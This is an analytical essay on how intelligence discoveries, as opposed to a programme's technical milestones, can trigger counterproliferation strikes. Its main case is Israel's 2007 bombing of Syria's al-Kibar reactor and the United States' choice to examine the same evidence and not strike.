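# Intelligence discoveries as triggers for counterproliferation strikes

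## What does it mean for a discovery, and not a program's progress, to trigger a strike?

A counterproliferation strike is a military attack meant to stop another state from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some attackers wait until the weapons program is about to cross a technical line. Others strike when they have just learned something about the program, even though it has barely advanced. The clearest example is a building in the desert of eastern Syria, near the Euphrates, that Israel bombed in September 2007. The building had changed little that spring, but photographs from the inside had shown Israel that it housed a nuclear reactor, which nothing on the outside revealed.

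A milestone is a technical step, such as loading a reactor with fuel, that changes what a program can do. A discovery is new evidence that sharply changes what an observer believes about a program, whether or not the program itself has changed. The evidence may emerge years after the activity it reveals, and the observer's new belief may be wrong.

Few cases bear on the subject. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007. The American government had the same evidence and chose not to attack. In June 2025 Israel went to war with Iran amid a dispute over whether Iranian scientists had begun secret work on a bomb. The exposure of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002 led to inspections and diplomacy but no bombing. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. In the last case, which is hypothetical, a government learns something alarming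 about a rival's AI project, whose progress it cannot judge from outside.

### What outsiders can see of a bomb program

How much a discovery matters depends on how much was visible beforehand. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, divides the route to a nuclear weapon into three stages. A state must obtain fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. It must turn that material into a working device that a missile or aircraft can carry, a step specialists call weaponization. It must also have the missile or aircraft and fit the weapon to it.

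A state can produce fissile material in two ways. One is to enrich natural uranium, which contains only about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235. An enrichment plant, now usually a hall of gas centrifuges, raises that share to around 90 percent for a weapon. The other is to irradiate uranium in a reactor, which converts some of it into plutonium. The plutonium cannot be used in a bomb until a chemical plant separates it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", its rough estimate of the amount needed for one weapon.

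According to the Office of Technology Assessment, making plutonium or enriched uranium is the hardest part of building a bomb and, apart from a test explosion, the most visible. It takes large plants and special equipment. It also determines how soon a state can have a bomb, because a state with a design still needs the material. Governments therefore pay attention to breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decided to.

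"Most visible" is a relative term, though. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, review what satellites and air sampling can detect from a distance. Reprocessing is easier to detect than most other steps, partly because it releases the gas krypton-85. Centrifuge plants are the hardest to find. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* reports that nobody had yet fielded a robust sensing system, partly because of the cost and partly because simple countermeasures were easy. Even a reactor can escape notice. American officials said in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) that the building at al-Kibar showed none of the expected outward signs, such as massive ventilation, a large power supply or a cooling system.

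Weaponization produces even fewer visible signs. The components are explosive charges, a reflector around the core, firing electronics and a source of neutrons to start the reaction. Small teams can work on all of them in ordinary laboratories. A competent designer doesn't need a test to be confident that a simple fission weapon will work. Finished weapons are also small. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, pointed out that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them. Missiles are easier to track because their developers have to flight-test them.

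Outsiders can often date the milestones of declared plants because inspectors visit them and weigh what they produce. But outsiders learn about weaponization and secret plants mostly through discoveries, such as a document, a defector, or an intercepted conversation.

### What sets the date of an attack

At least three things can determine when a government attacks. The first is the state of the program, meaning what it has built and what it will soon be able to do. The second is what the attacker believes about the program. The third is military opportunity, which may be unrelated to the other two. For example, the enemy's air defenses may be down, its allies may be weak, or a friendly power may have agreed to help.

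Intelligence agencies may learn of a change in a weapons program years after it happens, as the American agencies did in 2007. According to Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, they had almost finished a new estimate on Iran by June of that year, and the draft repeated their 2005 judgment that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Then new information arrived, and the analysts reopened the work, checking among other things whether Iran had planted it. The published estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), opened with the finding that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. (By "program" the council meant weapon design and covert enrichment. Iran's declared enrichment plant kept operating.) The discovery weakened the case for war. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, wrote that it removed any grounds for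 military action for the foreseeable future. Critics concluded that agencies that had taken four years to notice a halt might take as long to notice a restart.

More often the three change together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an attack. The Israeli case for war in June 2025, as Just Security's *Why War?* (2025) reconstructs it, combined all three. Iran's stock of enriched uranium was growing fast, Israeli intelligence believed that weapons work was under way, and Iran's allied militias had been devastated while its missile arsenal was recovering. American analysts had the same information but reached a different conclusion about Iran's intentions. Two governments can therefore infer different deadlines from the same program, which is reason enough to treat belief as a separate cause.

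### Prompting, targeting and justifying

The phrase "rested on intelligence" is ambiguous when applied to an attack, because intelligence can contribute in any of three ways. It can prompt the decision to attack. It can determine the target of an attack that the government has already decided on, as when an air force planning a campaign learns which laboratory houses the weapon designers. Or it can help justify the attack, to allies beforehand or to the public afterwards.

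The roles are easy to confuse because the same evidence may fill different ones at different times. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) and the accompanying briefing set out the case against the Syrian reactor in April 2008, more than seven months after Israel bombed it. By then the purpose was diplomatic, as officials hoped that disclosure would press North Korea to give a full account of its nuclear dealings and would strengthen the case against Iran's enrichment. Washington's aims in publishing the evidence do not by themselves show why Israel struck in 2007, even where the same photographs were used in both years.

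To tell whether a discovery triggered a strike, it helps to ask whether the attack would have come when it did if the program had been the same but the evidence had been missing. If not, the discovery was the trigger. If so, a milestone or a military opportunity determined the timing, and the evidence at most helped to pick targets or to persuade.

A discovery can trigger a strike even when a milestone in the program sets the deadline. Suppose a government learns in March that its neighbor has a secret reactor, due to start in the autumn, and bombs it in September. The discovery triggered the strike, because without it there would have been no attack in September. The approaching start explains why the government did not wait until the following spring. The discovery is still the trigger even if the government might have found the reactor later by some other means, because the test is whether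 the attack would have happened when it did. An attack six months later would have been a different attack, perhaps on a reactor full of fuel.

False evidence can pass the test as easily as true evidence, because the test is whether the evidence led the attacker to strike. The test is hard to apply because outsiders seldom know why an attacker acted. Leaders who have ordered a strike have every reason to say afterwards that new intelligence left them no choice, so their account of the timing is weak evidence unless records from before the attack support it.

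Officials like to call an attack preemptive because preemption is much easier to defend legally and morally than prevention, so the label deserves similar caution. A preemptive attack responds to an attack that the other side has begun or, on good evidence, is about to begin, while a preventive attack responds to a danger that the attacker expects to grow later. Israel's military chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the June 2025 operation a preemptive blow, and cited Iran's missile efforts, its nuclear advances and the weakening of its allies. Those grounds concern what Iran might do later, so by these definitions the attack was preventive. The same is true of almost any strike on a weapons program. A discovery would make an attack preemptive only if it revealed an assault in preparation, and finding a half-built reactor does not reveal one.

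### What a confidence level grades

A head of government rarely sees raw evidence without an analytic judgment attached. In the American system, that judgment often carries a confidence level of high, moderate (or medium) or low. The National Intelligence Council's 2007 estimate defines these levels. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the question allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible, but not of high enough quality or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is doubtful, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the analysts have serious worries about the sources.

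*Analytic Standards* (2015), the current rules from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), assigns percentages to terms of likelihood: "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The 2007 estimate shows why, since it assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material. That judgment was partly a better-than-even chance and partly a guess, and a hurried reader could take it for either one.

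The two scales exist because the same probability can be based on very different evidence. An analyst may put the chance that a building is a weapons laboratory at 70 percent based on years of imagery and several independent sources, or on the word of one defector. Nobody deciding whether to bomb the building should treat these estimates alike, because the one based on the defector could fall to 20 percent next week if the defector's story is discredited.

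American officials relied heavily on this distinction when they described the Syrian reactor. At the *Background Briefing* they expressed high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that its plutonium was for weapons. When reporters took the low rating for doubt, one official replied that it was "not more or less sure", only a way of marking where the body of evidence was small. The officials believed the reactor was for weapons because they could think of no other use for it, but they rated their confidence low because they had not found the other parts of a weapons program.

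A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University suggests that it is incoherent to be nearly sure of something with low confidence. Its example is a judgment that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, held with low confidence. On this view, probability and confidence are distinct, but thin evidence limits how extreme a probability anyone can sensibly hold. That seems right as far as it goes, and it means that a confidence level carries some information about how likely the judgment is to be true. The Syrian case is less absurd than the invasion example, though, because the officials were reasoning by elimination, which can support a strong belief without any documents about warheads. The 2015 standards allow confidence to rest on logic as well as on sources, so the same judgment might well earn a higher confidence level under them. That is uncertain, however, because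 the paper found that the agencies disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

Judgments made with high confidence can also be wrong. In 2005, U.S. intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007, they had high confidence that it had stopped work on them in 2003.

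### Why hidden programs make discovery decisive

When a state develops its program openly, its rivals can follow its progress fairly closely, and if they attack, they are likely to do so after a milestone. If the state hides the program, a rival's estimate stays the same while the work advances. A single piece of evidence can then show the rival, in the same week, that the program exists, how far it has come and that its owner meant to conceal it. The concealment counts as evidence of intent, and the rival has to ask what else is hidden.

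The political scientist Vipin Narang, who sorts nuclear aspirants by strategy, expects most future ones to hide their programs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb*, a review of his book. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, he explains that a state without a powerful protector has no other option, even though most hiders get caught along the way.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, give the theoretical reason why secrecy is so dangerous. Suppose a state is thinking of building a bomb, and a stronger rival would rather fight than let it succeed. If the rival could see the decision to build, it could credibly threaten war at once, and the first state would not spend the money. In their model, perfect information always brings peace, however large the shift in power that the bomb would cause. If the work may go undetected, the first state is tempted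 to finish the bomb before the rival can respond. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that any program exists. War becomes more likely as the rival's information gets worse, and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the losses from fighting.

The model therefore allows for a strike that no discovery triggers. Debs and Monteiro interpret the invasion of Iraq this way. They argue that the attacks of September 11, 2001 made American leaders less willing to tolerate a long-standing uncertainty about Iraqi weapons, which inspections could not remove. In their view, this lower tolerance explains the timing without a program milestone or a discovery. Their argument explains why hidden programs invite attack in general, but it does not predict that an attack will come just after a discovery. That has to be established case by case.

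States keep hiding their programs despite these odds because a regime can survive getting caught. Narang says leaders often calculate that they will "lose the program but not the regime". Bashar al-Assad lost his reactor in 2007 and ruled Syria until December 2024.

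## How did photographs of al-Kibar lead Israel to bomb it?

Syria had been building at al-Kibar for about six years when Israel obtained photographs from inside the building in March 2007. Israeli aircraft destroyed it six months later, on the night of September 5. Israel did not admit to the attack until March 2018, when, according to Melman (2018) in *Outside the Box*, a Supreme Court ruling forced the military censor to let Israeli journalists report it. Much of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials, and from Israeli politicians and spy chiefs who have quarrelled over the credit ever since. These sources agree on most of the story but tend to differ where someone's reputation is at stake.

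### A building that analysts could not identify

The earliest clues were dealings between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians, which American intelligence agencies learned of in 2001. Analysts then reviewed earlier material they hadn't understood at the time and concluded that the contacts had probably begun by 1997. The *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* reports that senior staff from Yongbyon, the complex where North Korea makes its plutonium, visited Syria several times before construction started at al-Kibar in 2001. It also reports that in 2002 North Koreans were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and looking for a part for a gas-cooled reactor. By 2003 the agencies thought the cooperation was probably nuclear, but they didn't know what the two countries were making or where.

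Little of this reached the public. The CIA sent Congress regular unclassified reports on proliferation between 2001 and 2006, but Crail's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* notes that none mentioned North Korea as a possible supplier of nuclear technology. A 2004 report instead raised the concern that Syria had received help from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani official who ran a nuclear trafficking network.

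In 2005 the agencies received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA in 2007, dates the find a year earlier. In Ynetnews' *Ex-CIA director*, an interview about his memoirs, he said that in 2004 the agency responsible for satellite imagery marked the site "enigmatic" and American eavesdroppers picked up transmissions from the area to North Korea in a code the CIA could not break.

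Analysts could not at first tell what the building was for. The Syrians had hidden the reactor hall's profile, which was much like Yongbyon's, behind thin curtain walls and a light false roof, and the only good images in the archive were taken after this work was finished. Hayden compared the disguised building to a Walmart. Even in October 2007, when the world already knew that Israel had bombed something in Syria, the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group, could label the tall building in a commercial satellite image from that August only as "possible reactor construction" (ISIS 2007).

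Bashar al-Assad also took care with communications, because he believed Israel listened to every telephone call in Syria. General Muhammad Suleiman ran the project through an organization separate from the rest of the defense establishment, and sent important messages in wax-sealed envelopes by motorcycle courier. Even the Syrian army's chief of staff did not know about the reactor.

Israel began to suspect Syria after Muammar Gaddafi admitted in late 2003 that Libya had a nuclear weapons program, which had bought its know-how from Khan. Israeli military intelligence went back through its files to see what else it had missed and found reports that Khan had visited Syria. Officers told Melman that by late 2004 they believed Syria had some kind of nuclear program, and Globes' *Israel provides first-ever confirmation of Syrian nuclear reactor attack* gives the same year. Israel had not yet linked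 this suspicion to a particular building.

*When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022), a reconstruction based partly on interviews with the main participants, traces Israel's suspicions about the building to the summer of 2006. Amos Yadlin, the head of military intelligence, told Prime Minister Ehud Olmert that it might be a reactor, and by November 1 his analysts judged that it probably had some nuclear use. Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, disagreed. He thought Syria lacked the skill to build a reactor, let alone build one without Israel noticing. Yadlin pressed for proof, and the Mossad began looking for it.

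### What the photographs added

*The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on about two dozen Israeli and American officials. In the first days of March 2007, Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, was in Vienna for a meeting of the IAEA's board. Mossad agents entered his lodgings while he was out, copied the contents of his computer and left within the hour. The files included roughly three dozen color photographs, most of them more informative than satellite imagery could be.

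The photographs revealed a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor under construction. In this design, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons so that unenriched uranium can sustain a chain reaction, and carbon dioxide carries the heat away. The design suits a country that wants plutonium and has no enrichment plant. One picture, taken before workers poured the surrounding concrete, showed rows of vertical tubes in the top of the reactor vessel. Some were for control rods, which regulate the reaction, and others were for loading and removing fuel. The arrangement closely resembled the one at Yongbyon, and only North Korea had built a reactor of this type in the previous 35 years.

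Another picture showed the vessel's steel liner before installation, and a third showed it in place. A network of small pipes ran over the liner's outer surface to carry water that would protect the concrete from heat and radiation. It is hard to think of an innocent building that needs these parts. American officials considered other uses, but found that the site lacked the turbines and fuel storage of an oil-fired power station and the outgoing pipes of an irrigation or water-treatment works. It also had no power lines, so the reactor was not there to make electricity.

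The agencies had to show that the reactor in the photographs was inside a particular building in the desert, and they did it by matching small details. An analyst could start from a crawlspace visible behind the reactor, follow it to a wall, then to a window with a ventilation duct running out of it, and find the same duct and window in the satellite image. Doors and holes in the walls matched as well. The photographs spanned several years, and some showed the outside of the building before the false walls went up, which the archived satellite images did not. The Americans built a three-dimensional computer model from this evidence. When the Syrians blew up the ruins in October 2007, they exposed the heavy concrete structures inside, which were where the model had placed them.

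Later findings also support the identification of the building as a reactor. IAEA inspectors who visited in 2008 found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli bombs. The agency eventually concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

Accounts differ on how, where and when Israel got the pictures. Makovsky writes that agents broke into a home in Vienna, while Melman says it was a hotel room there and counts 35 photographs. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported in 2009 that the Mossad had planted spyware on a Syrian official's laptop in a hotel. iTnews' *Mossad laptop hack behind nuclear strike, reports suggest* relays that version, placing the hotel in London and the operation in late 2006. The New Republic's *Uncovering Syria's Secret Nuclear Site* quotes the magazine as saying the Mossad obtained construction plans, letters and hundreds of photographs.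 A later book, the subject of Ynetnews' *The long road to Syria*, also places the break-in in London but dates it to the end of July 2007. That is too late for the original discovery, since Dagan was showing the pictures to officials in Washington in April.

The year Israel obtained the photographs matters more here than the city. According to Ynetnews' *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007*, the Mossad had about ten images of the interior in 2006. If so, Israel had strong evidence for some months before it began to plan an attack, and the discovery led to the strike less directly than it appears. The 2006 date is hard to reconcile with Wertman's account, in which the Mossad's director was still dismissing the idea of a reactor in November 2006 and Olmert approved the Vienna operation because nobody had proof. A few pictures may have arrived at the very end of that year.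 The March 2007 date has better support, and it fits the American officials' statement that the conclusive information reached them that spring.

### From the briefing to the bombing

Dagan took the findings to Olmert on March 8, according to Makovsky, or March 13, according to Wertman. Olmert decided almost at once that Israel could not let the reactor operate. A small team under Yaakov Amidror, a retired intelligence general, checked the evidence independently and came to the same view. After that, the argument within the Israeli government was about when and how to stop the reactor.

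Israel had already attacked a reactor in 1981, when Prime Minister Menachem Begin sent aircraft to destroy Iraq's Osirak. Israelis have since used the name "Begin doctrine" for the idea that their country will not let a hostile neighbor acquire nuclear weapons. Yadlin (2018) writes in *The Begin Doctrine* that the doctrine is difficult to apply to a reactor because an attacker can bomb one only before it goes "hot", meaning before it has run and filled its core with radioactive material. An attack that early looks illegitimate to the rest of the world, but by the time the danger is plain enough to justify one, it is too late. Al-Kibar stood about 900 yards from the Euphrates, and Israel's atomic energy committee estimated that bombing it once it was running would endanger millions of people through contamination.

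Olmert held the early discussions at his official residence because reporters watched his office closely. The defense minister, the chief of staff and the intelligence chiefs met there on most Fridays from late March, and each of them signed a secrecy agreement. Olmert briefed the former prime ministers one at a time. In April he told the Americans, hoping they would do the bombing themselves. American intelligence agencies confirmed the evidence, but on July 13 President George W. Bush told Olmert that he preferred diplomacy. Olmert answered that Israel would act alone.

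By then the Israelis also disagreed among themselves. Ehud Barak, a former prime minister and chief of staff, became defense minister in mid-June. In *When Israel Struck Syria's Reactor*, Barak (2022) writes that he found a government ready to attack within a week or two, but with only two plans, both bad. One was a massive air attack, nicknamed "Fat Shkedi" after the air force commander, Eliezer Shkedi. It would surely destroy the reactor, but Israel would have to fight Syria's air force and air defenses, and Syria could hardly pretend afterward that nothing had happened. The other was quiet enough to avoid a war but might leave the reactor standing. Barak told the planners to find a way to destroy the reactor without starting a war. About a week later Shkedi sketched a much smaller raid on a paper napkin, and Yadlin proposed a different operation that needed two months to prepare. Barak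 set a target of September 1 for having both ready.

Many of Barak's colleagues thought he was stalling. An official commission was due to report on Olmert's conduct of the 2006 war in Lebanon, and if the report brought Olmert down, Barak might order the strike himself and take the credit. Barak calls this "complete nonsense". Such motives are nearly impossible to establish from memoirs. In his favor, the plan Israel used in September did not exist when he arrived, and the war that everybody feared did not follow. However, he came close to accepting the main danger of delay, which was that the reactor would go hot before Israel bombed it. Makovsky reports that he argued in cabinet that Israel could safely bomb the reactor even shortly after it went hot. Barak says he only pointed out that Israel would have had to find a way if it had discovered the reactor too late.

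The quarrel peaked on August 1, when a general began to read ministers the military's recommendation to strike as soon as possible. Barak ordered him to stop, saying that officers could not recommend action to the cabinet before the defense minister had approved it. Olmert took the notes and read them out himself.

The factual question behind the personal feud was how long Israel could wait. Barak's experts told him in June that the reactor was about three months from going hot, and that Israel would certainly know if time began to run out sooner. The military recommended striking by September or October, partly so that any war would come before winter. Melman reports that the conclusion in August was that the opportunity would last until November. The Israeli military's statement, in WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018), gives the expected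 date as "toward the end of 2007".

Barak's case for patience depended heavily on getting a warning before the reactor started, and the American evidence suggests that he could not count on overhead photographs to provide one. In early June the Israelis had learned that Syria was building two water channels between the reactor and the river, one to bring in cooling water and one to carry away the heated water. By early August the pipeline and pump house looked finished. American officials said that after that they had seen everything they could expect to see from outside, and had to assume that the reactor might start at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely. Nobody had found a source of fuel either, which, as Crail notes, left the start date unclear. The cabinet might have had a few days or several months to act.

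Makovsky writes that an Israeli special unit went to within a mile of the site in June to photograph it and collect soil. According to a chronology published by Ynetnews, the mission took place in August and was cut short when Syrian troops spotted the team. Wertman gives no date for the mission but says that by the end of August the soil samples had revealed tiny traces of uranium, which the Israelis took as a sign that the reactor was almost ready. The traces were weak evidence for this because, according to the American officials, Syria had not yet loaded any fuel when Israel bombed the site. They can at most have shown that somebody had brought uranium there.

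On September 5 the security cabinet voted for the attack, with one abstention, and left the method and timing to Olmert, Barak and Foreign Minister Tzipi Livni. The three met right afterward. The chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, recommended carrying out the smaller raid that night, and they agreed. Eight aircraft took off shortly before midnight, flew up the Mediterranean coast and along the Turkish border, jammed Syria's air defenses and dropped about 17 tons of explosives on the building. Yadlin later wrote that Israel had destroyed the reactor without casualties. Israel had none, but Makovsky estimates that the strike killed at least ten workers, and perhaps as many as three dozen.

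### Secrecy, and the leak that may have set the date

Syria could have protected the reactor easily if it had known that Israel was aware of it. Assad could have moved anti-aircraft weapons or civilians to the site, and American and Israeli officials both imagined him opening a kindergarten next door. The building had relied on obscurity for protection until March 2007, so it had almost no other defenses. Israel therefore needed to act before the reactor started and before Assad learned that it had been discovered. The number of people who might tell him kept growing. According to *Red Light, Green Light*, Doran's review of Yaakov Katz's book on the operation, about 2,000 people knew of the reactor by September.

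Israel also kept silent to prevent a war after the strike. Assad had broken his obligations to the IAEA by hiding a reactor, and he could not complain about losing it without admitting that it existed. Psychologists who had profiled him for the Israeli military thought he would let the matter drop if Israel did not boast. Syria did not retaliate. It announced that Israeli planes had dropped some munitions in the desert and that its air defenses had driven them off.

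According to several accounts, Israel chose the date of the strike because it feared a leak. Ynetnews reported that an American journalist had asked the Israeli embassy in Washington about a Syrian reactor, and ran the story under the heading "The American journalist who triggered the strike". The Jerusalem Post's *After a decade Israel admits* attributes the worry to a request for information that Fox News had sent to the Pentagon. Melman repeats a rumor that Dagan himself had tipped off the journalist to hurry the politicians.

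The sequence of events supports this only partly, if at all. Olmert told his commanders on August 31 that he would convene the cabinet on September 5 to approve the operation, and Wertman dates the journalist's question to the day before that meeting. Barak says that he and Olmert chose the date around September 1, when the two quiet plans were nearly ready, and that they always intended to strike on the night of the vote so that nobody would have time to talk. Barak has some interest in playing down the alarm, since he had dismissed two earlier warnings of leaks and argued for taking more time. But Wertman's chronology relies largely on Olmert's memoir and on Katz, and Olmert had no reason to help Barak's case.

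The journalist's question probably ruled out further delay. Ashkenazi told the ministers on September 5 that the aircraft had to go that night in case the story broke, and a minister who still had doubts would have found it hard to ask for another week. The leak may have made a likely date certain, but it brought the attack forward by a few days at most.

### Would Israel have struck without the photographs?

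Three weeks before the break-in in Vienna, Olmert was trying to open peace talks with Syria. On February 15 he asked the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, to find out whether Assad would agree to secret negotiations. Erdogan reported in April that Assad was willing, but by then Olmert had seen the photographs and was planning to bomb the building at al-Kibar. Military intelligence had suspected the building since the previous summer, but Israel didn't start planning an attack until late March. Few cases of preventive attack show so clearly how policy changed after a discovery, and the evidence for that change doesn't depend on what Israeli leaders later said about their reasons.

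The Israelis might have identified the reactor that summer without the photographs. The missing cooling system was one of the main reasons American analysts had not recognized the building, and from June onwards satellites could see the Syrians digging channels to the river. Yadlin's analysts, who were already suspicious, might have drawn the right conclusion. But they would then have had only a few months to convince a skeptical Mossad, a cabinet that had just come through a bad war, and the Americans, with only some pipes as evidence. The photographs count as the trigger because an Israeli attack in September 2007 seems very unlikely without them.

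Others emphasize the reactor's progress. Ynetnews' *The next-generation version of the 'Begin Doctrine'*, an opinion article prompted by the 2025 war with Iran, argues that Israel attacked in both 1981 and 2007 just before an irreversible nuclear milestone. Hayden lent this view some support in a 2008 speech, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2008), saying that the situation had become "critical" in late summer as the reactor neared operation. The reactor's approaching start certainly explains why Olmert would not accept a diplomatic process that might last into the winter, and why Barak could win a delay of weeks but not of a year. Olmert would have found Bush's proposal much harder to refuse if the reactor had been three years from completion.

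Syria was going to finish the reactor at about the same time whether or not anyone had looked at Othman's computer, but Israel's leaders felt no urgency about it until March 2007. Within the six months that followed, the exact date of the strike depended more on waiting for Bush's answer and preparing Shkedi's smaller raid than on anything that happened at al-Kibar.

### Six years late

Whether the discovery was a triumph depends on whether one considers the six years Israel missed the reactor or the six months between finding and bombing it. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* calls the discovery a "stunning intelligence coup". Tamir Pardo, who was deputy head of the Mossad in 2007 and later its chief, told Melman that Syria had built a reactor "under our noses", in a neighboring country Israel thought it knew thoroughly. He compared the lapse to 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised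 Israel in the Yom Kippur War. Harel and Benn report in *No Longer a Secret* that several senior intelligence people consider it the worst failure since that war.

Some of this is rivalry between agencies. Pardo was criticizing military intelligence, whose officers regard the discovery as one of their great achievements. The Mossad's leadership had dismissed their suspicions in 2006. Pardo also blamed Washington, calling the episode "a resounding failure by the Americans" in The Forward's *Israel's Secret Raid On Syria's North Korean-Made Nuclear Reactor*. The Americans had noticed the contacts with North Korea years before and had the building on file by about 2005.

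The substance of the criticism is still hard to dispute. Had Israel found the reactor in 2003, it could have tried exposure, inspections and pressure on North Korea, and kept bombing in reserve for years. Because it found the reactor when construction was almost finished, it had only months to verify the evidence, consult its ally and prepare for a possible war. Much of the urgency Olmert felt in the summer of 2007 came from this late discovery.

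## Why did the United States accept the evidence and decline to strike?

In April 2007, Meir Dagan showed Michael Hayden the photographs, and Hayden took them to the White House the next day. Hayden told Ynetnews that President Bush gave him two orders, to be sure and to let nothing leak. Both were reasonable, since Bush's agencies had been wrong about Iraqi weapons in 2002 and a leak would have told Assad that his reactor was no longer a secret. But the orders conflicted, because analysts usually become surer by showing the evidence to more experts, and every additional expert might talk. Bush put the CIA in charge and severely limited access, so the agency had to get outside opinions from people who were told as little as possible.

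### Checking the photographs

Dagan never told Hayden where the pictures came from. Hayden did not suspect the Mossad of forging them, but somebody else might have planted forgeries for the Mossad to find, so he first had his experts look for signs of tampering. Their only doubts were about one picture, in which the writing on the side of a truck looked as if someone had added it with editing software.

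Even forgeries that passed that test would have had to match American satellite images of the building and each other. The CIA's three-dimensional model confirmed that the photographs matched both. Makovsky reports that the agency responsible for satellite imagery, nuclear experts at the Department of Energy and an outside proliferation specialist also judged the pictures valid.

The CIA also used red teams, a term that normally means analysts assigned to argue against the prevailing interpretation. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with senior officials, describes two teams with opposite assignments. One was a private-sector specialist with a top-secret clearance, assigned to show that the building was a reactor. Anyone given that task will probably find a case to make, but the answer carried some weight because nobody had told the analyst where the building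 was. Within a few days the analyst recognized a North Korean reactor from the pictures alone.

The other team, drawn from the CIA's own weapons analysts, had the harder job of proving that the building was something else. They spent a week considering possibilities such as a chemical weapons plant, a missile facility and a vanity project of Assad's, but had particular trouble explaining the photographs of the interior. The best-supported alternative was a mock-up, which Assad might have built because he wanted somebody to bomb it, for reasons unknown. The team concluded that the building was either a nuclear reactor or a fake one. Hardly anyone thought a fake was likely, and Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, said the exercise had made officials more confident that the building was a reactor.

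Hayden had also told the team to argue that the reactor was not meant to make plutonium for a weapon. On this point, Zenko reports only that the red teams found no reprocessing plant and no sign of work on a bomb. The CIA's confidence levels reflected how much easier it is to test what a building is than what its owner intends to use it for.

### What Hayden told Bush

Hayden reduced the findings to four judgments. He had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had been cooperating on nuclear matters for about ten years. He had medium confidence that North Koreans had helped build this reactor, and low confidence that the reactor was part of a nuclear weapons program.

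Some of these confidence ratings were very new. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011) write in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* that analysts had low confidence in any nuclear cooperation until Israel produced the photographs. All three served in the administration and took part in its deliberations.

The medium grade is understandable, even though the reactor closely resembled the one at Yongbyon, because the design goes back to a British reactor, Calder Hall, and had been in circulation for a long time. At the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, a reporter asked whether Syria could have acquired the technology without North Korean help. The officials said that their confidence had risen because of events after the bombing, such as a senior North Korean delegation's visit to Syria soon afterwards to meet people from the secret program.

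The low confidence rating caused most of the later argument. The agencies had found no reprocessing plant and no team designing a warhead, and they did not know where Syria would get fuel for the reactor. In Bangor Daily News' *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011), Hayden says he still told Bush that the reactor was part of a weapons program. He saw no other use for it and doubted that Syria would have taken such a risk for anything less.

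A listener could easily mistake low confidence for doubt. After the 2008 briefing, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Cloak and stagger* criticized the CIA's "linguistic fumbling" because officials had presented strong evidence about the reactor and then announced low confidence that a weapons program existed.

The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis questioned the reasoning as well as the wording. He could not see why the lack of a known reprocessing plant reassured anyone, since the agencies might not know where it was. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), he cites a 1978 government report on how quickly and secretly a state could build one. Syria would also not have needed a reprocessing plant until the reactor had run for some time. The failure to find one by June 2007 was therefore weak evidence that the reactor was not meant for weapons, although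 it was a fair reason to think that a Syrian bomb was not close.

### The argument over what to do

Hadley gave the policy question to a small group with a deliberately dull name, the Drafting Committee. Its members could not circulate the options on government computers or take papers out of the Situation Room.

None of the options was good. The United States could hand the evidence to the IAEA, but Hayden expected Assad to stall the inspectors while Syria hid what it had. A commando team might not be able to carry enough explosives, and the Syrians might capture it. The CIA looked into sabotaging the reactor before it started operating, but the agency's deputy director, Stephen Kappes, thought this was unlikely to succeed. B-2 stealth bombers could destroy the building, and Hayden did not think Syria's air defenses would stop them. The main objection to bombing was that Syria might respond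 by starting a war.

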